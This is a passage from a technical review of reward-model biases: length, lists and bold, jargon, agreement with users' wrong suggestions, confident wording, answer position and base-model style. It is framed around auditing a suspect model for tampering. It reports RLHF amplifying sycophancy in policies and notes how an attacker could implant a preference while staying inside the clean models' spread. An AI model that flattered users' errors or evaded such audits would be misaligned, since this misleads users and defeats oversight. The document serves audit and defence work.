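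The older reward models preferred longer answers and the newer ones preferred shorter ones, but both the models and the task changed between the two studies, and either could explain the difference. The four older models, which preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, were scoring answers to everyday questions, while the four newer ones were marking school maths. An auditor who wants a baseline for length needs to compare the suspect model with reference models of about the same age, on the same kind of prompts.

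### Why a correlation with length is not a reward shift

The third column of the table is the rank correlation between length and score across all the responses in RewardBench 2. It is 1 if ranking the responses by length and by score gives the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. All five models have a positive correlation, even though four of them penalised the padded solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B has a correlation of 0.267, but lengthening the correct solutions lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points.

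Longer responses score higher partly because they differ from shorter ones in other ways, as the naive estimator's failures showed. For example, a response with complete reasoning is longer than one that stops halfway, and it deserves a higher score.

The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, although scores are comparable only within a prompt. If a reward model ignored length but happened to score all essays higher than all one-line factual answers, length and score would still be correlated.

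Data from Fein and colleagues show how much this matters. They generated 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Across the five models, the average size of the correlation was 0.316 with all responses pooled, but only 0.10 within each prompt (the table's last column gives the individual values). About two-thirds of the apparent relationship therefore disappears when responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, as in best-of-N sampling.

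Even the within-prompt figure isn't a reward shift, because the longer of two answers to one question may still be the better one. Nor does it give a size in points. For the ordinary kind of correlation, which Fein's team used within prompts:

correlation = (points gained per extra word) × (spread of lengths) / (spread of scores)

Here "points gained per extra word" is the slope of the best-fitting line, and the extra words may not have caused the gain. The same slope gives a larger correlation in a dataset where lengths vary more. A correlation of 0.6 could correspond to a slope of 0.1 points per hundred words in one reward model and 5 points per hundred words in another.

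The formula also applies only to the lengths that occur in the data. Among 64 natural solutions to the same maths problem, the correlation between length and score was within 0.03 of zero for each of the four newer models. A solution padded to nearly three times its original length is probably longer than any of these, which may be why the correlations don't reflect the penalty for padding.

### Lists and other formatting

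Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the more structured version of an answer won 89.5% of the time. They don't say whether the reward models or the judges made these choices, but judging by a later result, it was much more likely the reward models. After they retrained the reward models, the win rate for structure fell by 10.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of 10.2 points. A starting rate of 89.5% on the 95 usable pairs would give almost exactly that margin.

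The same paper found that people chose the structured version equally often. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on roughly 15% of the pairs according to one passage and 12.6% according to another, the lowest rate for any of the five features.

Such low disagreement is less impressive than it looks, because two raters who each independently picked the structured version 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 2 × 0.895 × 0.105 = 19% of pairs. The few pairs in which people preferred the plainer version are more informative. An 89.5% rate is 85 of 95 pairs, so there were 10 of these. The 12.6% disagreement is 12 pairs, which must split evenly, six in each direction, because people and reward models picked the structured version at the same rate. The reward models therefore agreed with people, on average, in only 4 of the 10 pairs.

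When two versions of the same answer differ in little except layout, people choose the list about as often as the reward model does (89.5%). In the training data, annotators chose the list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had one. This lower rate doesn't show that training exaggerated a mild preference, because accuracy or completeness often decides the vote in ordinary pairs.

If GPT-4o actually received the misprinted instruction for removing structure, many of the plainer versions may have kept their lists. The lopsided human vote suggests that the versions did differ noticeably, though possibly in more than layout.

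Zhang and colleagues, who also implanted format preferences, surveyed a wider range of formatting features in existing preference models. For each feature, such as bold text, they compared 200 pairs of responses, one with the feature and one with it removed. Of the seven models they tested, the table shows the three conventional reward models, which score one response at a time, and GPT-4 Turbo, which acted as a judge. Ties count as half a win.

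| Feature | ArmoRM | FsfairX | OffsetBias | GPT-4 Turbo (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 98% | 95.5% | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 50.5% | 68.5% | 84% | 75.75% |
| Emojis | 55% | 15% | 28% | 86.75% |
| Links | 27% | 64.5% | 62% | 87.25% |
| Exclamation marks | 34.5% | 28.5% | 38% | 80.5% |

Chance accounts for at most about 7 points either way, so most of the differences between models are real. All three reward models favour bold text but differ on almost everything else. ArmoRM is neutral on lists, so a strong preference for lists is common but not universal. OffsetBias favours lists more than FsfairX does, although its developers built it from FsfairX to be less biased.

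The figures for bold text are probably the least confounded, since removing bold changes no words. Turning a list into prose usually takes some rewording, and a clumsy edit would make the original win more often.

A judge's preference for emojis would be a misleading baseline for a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, favoured emojis in 87% of pairs, while the reward model FsfairX favoured them in 15%. An auditor using the judge as the baseline would therefore consider an 80% win rate for emojis ordinary, even though it would be very unusual compared with these three reward models.

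### Is a preference that people share spurious?

Reward models' preference for lists may not be a bias, since human votes suggest that lists often make an answer better. For example, someone who asks about the benefits of exercise can scan a numbered list faster than a paragraph. Reward models are meant to predict which answer people will prefer, and they do this fairly well for lists.

On the other hand, a paid annotator's quick vote may reflect how an answer looks more than how useful it is. Zhang and colleagues add that a preference for formatting causes problems even if people really have it. A policy in training can add bold text far more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so training tends to amplify the formatting. In one of their examples, GPT-4 compared two solutions to a problem about the length of a building's shadow. It preferred solution B because B was more rigorous,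 but switched to A after the researchers put some of A's text in bold without changing the mathematics.

Good presentation can also outweigh correctness. Shinoda and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better-styled answer is either right ("easy" pairs) or wrong ("hard" pairs). A reward model with 2 billion parameters chose the right answer in 86.7% of the easy pairs and 45.7% of the hard ones. A much stronger model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 92.8% and 52.4%. Both were close to chance when style and correctness conflicted, so the larger model still had the problem.

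The same preference can be justified for one prompt and spurious for another. A list suits a packing checklist, but it can break up an argument whose steps depend on each other. A single win rate averages over both cases. Developers need to separate them, but an auditor looking for tampering mostly doesn't, because the auditor is checking whether a preference is normal for reward models, and a strong preference for lists is normal whether or not it is justified.

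### Jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the four reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. So the reward models don't favour jargon overall, but they choose it more than twice as often as people do. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Two raters choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49%, so the models' choices did not help predict which version people would prefer.

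The training data may explain why reward models tolerate jargon more than people do. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, probably because answers with technical terms also tend to be more expert. In the controlled pairs, where the wording differs but the expertise doesn't, people reject the jargon four times out of five. The reward models seem to have learned to tolerate the jargon along with the expertise.

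However, the human rate depends on who is voting. GPT-4o was told to write the jargon version for a technically proficient audience, but the voters were members of the public reading answers to everyday questions. Doctors reading about blood pressure might well vote differently.

The instruction for vague answers was to mention many aspects of a topic without going into detail about any of them. The reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs. The researchers, who voted as experts, preferred it much less often, and the models disagreed with the researchers' majority vote on more than half of the pairs. The three judges also disagreed most with the human votes on vagueness and length.

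Some of this preference for vague answers may really be a preference for lists. In the one example the paper prints in detail, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of points with labels such as "Data Utilization". A reward model biased towards structure would favour the vague answer for its layout alone.

These preferences are also easy to change. The researchers retrained the reward models with 1,500 extra pairs in which the worse response was long, vague or full of jargon. The win rate fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for longer responses, from 47.5% to just over 23% for those with more jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vaguer ones. Nobody had tampered with either version, so both count as clean. An auditor who used only one version as a reference would underestimate how much clean models vary.

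### The main figures

For the win rates below, 50% means no preference. The maths rows instead give the change in how often a correct solution beats a wrong one, so zero is neutral. All the figures are for reward models, not judges.

| Feature | Reward models | Measure | Size | Human rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four trained on Skywork v0.2 data | Win rate | 60.1% | 33.7% | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
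| Length, school maths | DeBERTa (2023) | Change in accuracy with padding | +34.2 points | Not measured | Fein and colleagues |
| Length, school maths | Four newer models | Change in accuracy with padding | −7.5 to −25.0 points | Not measured | Fein and colleagues |
| Lists and structure | Four trained on Skywork v0.2 data | Win rate | 89.5% | About the same | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Lists | ArmoRM, FsfairX, OffsetBias | Win rate | 50.5% to 84% | Not measured | Zhang and colleagues |
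| Bold text | ArmoRM, FsfairX, OffsetBias | Win rate | 77.5% to 98% | Not measured | Zhang and colleagues |
| Emojis | ArmoRM, FsfairX, OffsetBias | Win rate | 15% to 55% | Not measured | Zhang and colleagues |
| Links | ArmoRM, FsfairX, OffsetBias | Win rate | 27% to 64.5% | Not measured | Zhang and colleagues |
| Jargon | Four trained on Skywork v0.2 data | Win rate | 47.5% | 20.9% | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
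| Vagueness | Four trained on Skywork v0.2 data | Win rate | About 61% | Much lower | Bharadwaj and colleagues |

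## How strongly do they favour agreement with the user and a confident tone?

Adding a user's wrong guess to a question made the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested switch away from 24% to 63% of their correct answers, depending on the model. The four reward models that Bharadwaj's team tested were roughly neutral in scoring flattering language. The preference for a confident tone is much stronger. Newer reward models usually score a plain statement above a hedged version of it, even if the statement is false.

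Researchers use "sycophancy" both for endorsing a user's mistake and for flattering the user. Suppose someone asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. A reply of "Yes, you're right" endorses the error. A reply that praises the question and explains that muscle can't turn into fat is flattering but correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns that scoring surface agreement can confuse politeness with endorsement, and recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately.

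### Siding with a wrong suggestion

Fein and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from four collections, which cover school maths, academic subjects, general facts and a mixture of reasoning tasks. The test has three steps:

1. The reward model scores each option as an answer to the plain question. The researchers keep the question only if the correct option scores highest.
2. They add a sentence to the user's message, "I think the answer is ...", which names either a wrong option or the right one.
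3. The reward model scores the answers again, and the researchers count how often it sides with the user.

Without the filter in step 1, the results would be hard to interpret, because following the user's suggestion can be sensible when the reward model would otherwise get the question wrong. On the remaining questions, an ideal reward model would follow wrong suggestions 0% of the time and right ones 100% of the time.

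| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B switch to the user's wrong suggestion about equally often, but probably for different reasons. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never switches away from a correct answer that the user has endorsed, so its switches look like deference. DeBERTa does so in 40% of cases, which a preference for agreement can't explain. It also performed at chance when picking correct maths solutions. A model that performs at chance passes the filter on some questions by luck, and any extra sentence can then change which answer it scores higher.

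Even for a good model, the switching rate depends on more than its preference for agreement. It also depends on how far ahead the right answer was to begin with. An auditor can separate the two by calculating a shift in points:

lead of the wrong answer = score(wrong answer) − score(right answer)

agreement shift = lead with the user's suggestion − lead without it

Each lead is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constants cancel. Two reward models can have the same preference for agreement but switch to the wrong answer at different rates. Suppose that, in both models, suggesting a wrong answer raises its score by 1.5 points relative to the right answer. A model that scores the right answer 2 points higher without the suggestion will still score it 0.5 points higher with the suggestion, but a model with a lead of 1 point will switch.

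### The spread among clean models

The five models side with wrong suggestions 43.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The margin of error on each rate is below 1 point, so the spread reflects real differences between the models. A suspect model that sided with wrong suggestions 60% of the time would still be within one standard deviation of the average, and DeBERTa's rate is higher with no known tampering. An attacker could also nearly double Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate, from 24% to 44%, and leave it at the average for clean models.

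Closely related models make a better, though imperfect, comparison. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, but their rates range from 23.7% to 43.1%. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B both started from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, but their rates are 30.8% and 58.3%.

How often a reward model sides with a wrong suggestion depends as much on the questions as on the model. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so on 75.6% of the school maths questions but only 26.5% of the questions from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the rates were 51.0% and 11.7%. On PlausibleQA alone, AllenAI-Llama-8B does better than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (33.6%), the reverse of their order in the table.

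Some of the switching may have little to do with the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that language models also shift their answers towards positions attributed to other sources. When the user and an outside source back different wrong answers, the models follow the outside source more often. If reward models behave similarly, part of their apparent sycophancy is a tendency to give too much weight to anything in the prompt. The auditor can test this by attributing the same suggestion to a textbook or a stranger instead of the user.

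This preference is hard to remove because using the context is often helpful. Fein and colleagues deleted the part of each reward model's internal state that best distinguished agreement from disagreement. On the academic questions, this lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of siding with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But among questions the model got wrong without help, the share it got right when given a correct suggestion also fell, from 82.6% to 37.2%.

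### The reward gap between agreeing and correcting

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured agreement by comparing average scores. For a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, they define:

reward gap = (average score of responses that agree) − (average score of responses that correct the user)

The averages are over the responses a given language model would write. A positive gap means the reward model favours agreement on that prompt.

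The prompts were factual questions with a misleading hint, and conversations in which the user challenges the first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three small open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. The set written to support the user scored higher than the accuracy-first set on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often after an "Are you sure?" challenge.

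These reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts. The 30–40% is not directly comparable to the switching rates above, because this test did not filter out questions that the reward model gets wrong even without a hint. A positive gap on such a question may come from that existing error rather than a preference for agreeing with the user. Agreement is also not always a mistake in this data, since one sample prompt asks for a favourite colour and suggests blue.

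Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style may also explain part of the gap. The instructions for agreeing responses forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so those responses may sound more assertive or encouraging. A reward model that favours an assertive tone would score them higher even if agreement itself had no effect on its scores.

The sign of the gap predicted the effect of best-of-N selection. The researchers divided the prompts by sign and sampled new responses from a different language model. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user's error more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on the rest. An average over all prompts would hide this, because a reward model could favour corrections overall and still push a policy towards agreement on a third of the prompts.

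For reinforcement learning, the formula for the optimal policy gives an exact version of the effect:

odds of agreeing after training = (odds before) × (average of e^(score/β) over agreeing responses) / (average of e^(score/β) over correcting responses)

If every agreeing response scores 0.1 higher than every correcting one, the odds of agreeing rise 7.4-fold at a β of 0.05, as in the earlier brand example. A policy that agreed 10% of the time would agree 45% of the time at the optimum. A policy that never agreed would not change, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

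When scores vary within each group, the average gap reliably shows which group optimisation will favour only if the optimisation is weak. Suppose a policy agrees with a user's error half the time, and every agreeing response scores 1. Nine in ten correcting responses score 0, and one in ten scores 5 because its explanation is unusually good. The correcting responses average 0.5, so the reward gap is +0.5 in favour of agreement. Best-of-N selects an agreeing response if none of the N candidates scores 5 and at least one agrees, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.45^N. This probability is 50% at N = 1 and 77% at N = 4, but only 4% at N = 64, because at least one candidate almost always scores 5. An auditor should therefore look at the highest scores in each group as well as the averages.

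Some evidence of the effect comes from actual training. Shapira and colleagues found that a language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies with a reward model built on Mistral-7B and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate their answers for sycophancy. The rating rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for one policy and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the other. With an edited reward model, the ratings ended at 0.04 and 0.03. The edit can weaken several preferences at once, so the lower ratings don't isolate the effect of favouring agreement.

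The preference for agreement presumably comes from the people who label the data. A rater may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person's beliefs are at stake. Thumbs-up clicks in a chatbot are this kind of feedback. If the conjecture is right, a reward model could favour agreement unusually strongly just because its developer collected labels from users instead of independent raters.

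### Flattering phrasing

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery on 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, without overdoing it. It then rewrote the result to remove that language.

Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The four reward models were close to people but slightly below them, at about 47%, a rate inferred from the paper's error margins. Retraining lowered the rate by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 22.8 to a rise of 6.9. For the 85 usable pairs, an interval that wide is consistent with a rate of about 47% or 61% before retraining, and only 47% is below the human rate. A model with no preference could score between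 39% and 61% on that many pairs by chance, so there is no sign of a preference in either direction.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, compared with about half expected for two raters choosing independently. However, people barely agreed with one another on these pairs, so their votes are a poor standard for judging the models.

The rewriting may also have changed more than the tone. An answer that validates the view that modern art is lazy may leave out the case for modern art, so that the two answers differ in opinion as well as in flattery. Some people may then choose the validating answer because they enjoy the validation, while others reject it because the counterargument is missing, and their choices could cancel out to give 50%.

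A reward model could still learn the judges' preference without any tampering if language models like these labelled its training data. An auditor who finds a preference for flattery should therefore check whether people or language models labelled the data.

### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model capable of answering a question should rank four possible answers in this order:

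score(correct, direct) ≥ score(correct, hedged) ≥ score(wrong, hedged) ≥ score(wrong, direct)

A needless hedge makes a correct answer less useful, while a hedge on a wrong answer at least warns the reader. A reward model should still score a correct answer above a wrong one, whether or not either one is hedged.

The reward models generally satisfy the first inequality but often violate the other two. The test uses the two fixed openings described earlier, one hedged ("I'm not entirely sure ...") and one direct. The table's first column gives the lowest and highest rates across the four question sets, the second gives the average rate, and the third gives the average drop in accuracy when the correct answer has the hedged opening.

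| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated directly | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 27–39% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 46% | 27.1 points |

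Across the five models, the hedge lowers accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, from about 66% to 44%. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the hedged correct answer lost to a direct wrong answer more often than it won.

Most of these models preferred direct answers to hedged ones about as often on questions they got wrong as on those they got right, though a reward model might reasonably tolerate hedging more on questions it can't answer. On school maths, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 100% of the time, whether or not it ranked that answer above the wrong one. The clearest exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, which preferred the direct version in 84.6% of the cases it got right and 23.5% of those it got wrong.

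DeBERTa most often preferred answers that agreed with the user's wrong suggestions, but its accuracy fell the least when a hedge was added. A reward model that looks unusual on one feature may be ordinary on another, so an auditor needs a separate baseline for each feature.

A win rate can also fail to reveal an implanted preference for confident wording. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B already prefers a direct wrong answer to a hedged one 99.3% of the time. An attacker who doubled the reward it gives for confidence could raise that rate by at most 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on a policy might be large. The auditor would have to compare score differences instead.

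The test covers only one hedge, and part of the penalty may be for its extra words. A policy trained with the reward model also doesn't always learn the preference. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The trained model's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level until they added a length penalty.

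### Stated confidence

A response can also state its confidence as a number or a label. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to responses from RewardBench. They compared copies of the same response with a high score (7 to 10) and a low score (0 to 3). ArmoRM consistently favoured the copy with the high confidence score, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When they gave the worse response a high confidence score and the better one a low score, ArmoRM chose the worse response much more often than it did without the scores.

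Preference datasets seldom contain such scores, as Leng and colleagues note, so reward models probably did not learn this preference from direct examples. They may have generalised from confident wording. A preference can therefore arise without being implanted, even if the feature hardly appears in the training data.

The preference is also easy to change. The same researchers retrained a reward model on examples that paired high confidence with good responses and low confidence with bad ones. It then favoured low confidence on the bad responses, and its choices between responses without confidence scores changed little.

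Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, because some models favour particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first and which label it preferred on that answer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.001 for DeBERTa, 0.068 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 0.182 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.271 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

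Even 0.350 is a weak correlation. Suppose there were only two labels, and a reward model answered half of the questions correctly and preferred "high" half of the time. A correlation of 0.35 would mean that it preferred "high" on 67.5% of the questions it got right and 32.5% of those it got wrong.

A correlation near zero doesn't show which labels the model prefers. It could come from a reward model that chose "high" for nearly every answer or from one that chose labels at random. An auditor looking for an implanted preference for confidence therefore also needs to know how often the model chooses each label.

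### When a preference for confidence is warranted

A reward model should usually prefer a correct answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. When it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, tone may be useful evidence, because language models hedge more when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A reward model with no other evidence would therefore be right to favour the unhedged answer.

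Hedging is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, though. In the same study, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the level of hedging identified the wrong one only 56% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. If training teaches a policy to drop the hedges from its wrong answers because hedging lowers the score, its tone no longer indicates whether an answer is correct.

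How much confidence to reward also depends on the cost of a mistake. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the cost of an error. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is:

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, which the paper suggests for homework help, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With λ = 100, its suggestion for medical diagnosis, the threshold is about 99%.

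A developer of a medical chatbot might therefore train a reward model to favour "I don't know" over an answer that is 90% likely to be right. The choice would be sensible, but the reward model would look very unusual beside general-purpose reference models, which mostly penalise any sign of doubt.

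## Do they favour an answer's position or the writing of their own model family?

Reward models show both preferences, but unevenly. Those that Fein and colleagues tested were 0 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the right answer was at one end of a list of options. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Sensitivity to a model's writing style matters more to an auditor, because language models write most test pairs.

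### Options listed inside the prompt

A conventional reward model scores each response separately, so it can't favour one for appearing first. *RightDiff* (2026) calls such models scalar reward models, to distinguish them from judges that compare two responses directly and whose verdicts can depend on the order.

Position can still affect a scalar reward model if the prompt contains a list. Fein and colleagues gave reward models multiple-choice questions with options A to D and moved the correct answer through the four positions. For each position, they recorded how often the response naming the correct answer scored highest. A reward model with no position preference would be equally accurate at all four, so they used the standard deviation of the four accuracies as their measure of position bias.

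In a second version, the prompt listed the options in a sentence ("The answer is either ...") and the response contained only the answer. Here they measured the gap in accuracy between listing the correct answer first and listing it last. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the four question sets.

| Reward model | Standard deviation across A to D | Gap between first and last in a sentence | Favoured end |
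|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 15.0–27.7 points | 12.8–37.2 points | Last |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.4–17.2 | 3.3–21.1 | First |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 2.0–9.2 | 2.1–9.5 | First |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.3–10.8 | 2.2–18.2 | First |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.8–7.6 | 0.0–24.3 | First |

Fein and colleagues summarise the standard deviations as 2% to 28%, although their smallest value is 0.8%. A reward model would have a standard deviation of about 28 points if, for example, it were some 60 points more accurate at one position than at the other three.

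In the multiple-choice version, the response names a letter, so a preference for "A" would look the same as a preference for the first position. The sentence version has no letters, and most of the gaps remain, so a letter preference can't fully explain them.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24.3 points on school maths, 1.8 on academic subjects and none on the mixed reasoning tasks. The maths responses in this test contain no working, so the reward model may often have little besides position to base its score on.

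Most brand probes don't list options, so position can't affect them in this way. But if an auditor's prompts ask which of four drinks to serve and always list the lemonade first, four of these five clean models might appear to favour the lemonade. Rotating the order of the drinks avoids this.

### Order effects in judges

Judges can depend on order far more. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed three judges the same comparisons from a collection of text summaries in both orders, and counted the verdicts that depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 of these. It chose whichever response came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 favouring the second response and 38 the first. The rest followed no clear pattern.

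The direction of position bias can change even for a single judge. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second response in 273 of its 329 order-dependent verdicts on the summaries. In a smaller test reported in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions. The task and instructions differed between the two tests, so an auditor can't look up a judge's position preference and subtract it.

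Showing a judge each pair of responses in both orders reveals which verdicts to distrust. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges agreed with a benchmark's reference answers on 60–69% of pairs where swapping the responses left the verdict unchanged, and on 47–51% where it reversed the verdict. The second figure has to be near half, because a verdict that reverses is right in only one of the two orders. Order presumably matters most when the responses are otherwise hard to tell apart, as in counterfactual pairs, which are nearly identical by design.

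Judges that grade against a written rubric also have position effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the positions instead of keeping them fixed changed the top-ranked response on 15–41% of prompts.

A judge's position preference can also reach a scalar reward model through its training labels. Suppose a developer always shows model X's response second, and the judge favours the second response in close calls, so the labels favour model X. The reward model's input doesn't include the order, so it can't learn to favour a position, but it can learn to favour whatever distinguishes model X's writing. Shuffling the order turns this systematic error into random noise. An auditor who finds an unexpected preference for one model's phrasing should check how the developer ordered the pairs before suspecting an attack.

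### A slight lean towards the base model

A reward model might favour text like that of its base model, the language model it was built from. Malik and colleagues tested this with responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. They scored all the responses with reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu, a set of models that the Allen Institute for AI derived from Llama.

Raw scores aren't comparable between reward models, so the researchers ranked the eight responses to each prompt, averaged the ranks, and compared the averages across reward models. If Llama's responses are simply better, every reward model should rank them highly. If there is a family preference, Llama-based reward models would rank them higher than Qwen-based ones do.

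Malik and colleagues found this pattern for all three kinds of base model. They describe the bias as slight but statistically significant, and they show it in charts without giving the values. It persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data also favoured Tulu's responses more than those trained on Skywork's data did, which is unsurprising because Tulu's preference data includes responses that a Tulu model wrote.

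This design deals well with differences in quality provided that all the reward models value quality in the same way, but they may not. For example, a Qwen-based reward model that is better at maths might rank Qwen's responses higher because it recognises more of the correct solutions in them.

Training can also work better when the reward model and the policy come from the same family. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu policy whose average score on a set of standard tasks was initially 54.1. With the nine better Tulu-based reward models trained on matching prompts, it reached 59.5 to 60.7. With three Llama-based reward models, it reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though those models were more accurate on RewardBench 2. If a shared family mainly inflated the scores of poor answers, the matched pairs should have done worse.

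Tulu and the Llama chat model are both built on the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training. Reference models that share only a family name with the suspect model may therefore be too different for a close comparison.

### Measuring closeness to a model's style

Fein and colleagues looked for a more general sensitivity to style. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the probability is higher for text like its own. The researchers computed:

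likelihood under model m = (log-probability that m assigns to the response) / (length in bytes)

closeness to m = (likelihood under m) − (median likelihood under the other models)

Subtracting the median under the other models is necessary because ordinary phrases are likely under every language model. Suppose a response has a log-likelihood of −0.50 per byte under one Qwen model and a median of −0.55 under the others. Its closeness to that model is +0.05, so it is more typical of that model than of the others.

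They used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and 4,800 responses that 24 different models wrote to real users' prompts. For each reward model, they calculated the rank correlation between a response's score and its closeness to each of the ten language models. The second column below gives the average absolute value of the ten correlations.

| Reward model | Average size | Qwen2.5-7B | Its own base model | Most negative |
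|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | +0.27 | +0.11 | −0.12 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | +0.24 | +0.06 | −0.12 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | +0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.10 | +0.18 | Not in the panel | −0.23 (Gemma-2-9B) |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in ranks it accounts for. This is about 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and 14% for 0.37, the largest correlation here.

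These results don't look like a preference for the reward model's own family. All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, have their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B has a slightly negative correlation with its own base model. Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models favour the styles of the newer Llama model and of Qwen2.5-7B to about the same extent.

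Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as contamination, meaning that reward models reward or penalise particular styles regardless of quality. But responses that resemble a capable model's may also be better. Qwen2.5-7B is much more capable than Qwen2.5-0.5B, and in all five reward models, responses closer to the smaller model's tend to get lower scores. The researchers found that the correlations persist when they calculated closeness in other ways, but none of those checks controls for quality. They also pooled responses to different prompts, even though scores for different prompts have different zero points.

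Quality can't easily explain every difference between reward models, though. A response's closeness to Llama-2-7B correlates at +0.16 with DeBERTa's scores and −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's. The same responses can't be both better and worse than average, so at least one of these reward models is responding to something other than quality.

### Policies that score too highly

Human votes offer a partial check on quality. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, compared the scores that five reward models gave to various chatbots with the chatbots' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. An Elo rating summarises many head-to-head votes, and the difference between two ratings predicts a win rate:

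expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The two broadly agreed, but some chatbots scored far higher than their ratings warranted. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained further on preference data. Its rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1272, so people should prefer it to GPT-4o-mini in about 42% of comparisons.

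Zhu and colleagues measured the discrepancy with a "mismatch degree":

mismatch = |reward model's predicted win rate − expected win rate| / (the larger of the expected win rate and 1 minus it)

The mismatch was 0.639 for a Llama-based Skywork reward model, which implies that it gave the Gemma model an average win probability of about 79% instead of 42%. The mismatches of the other four reward models ranged from 0.162 to 0.554. None of the five is known to have been tampered with.

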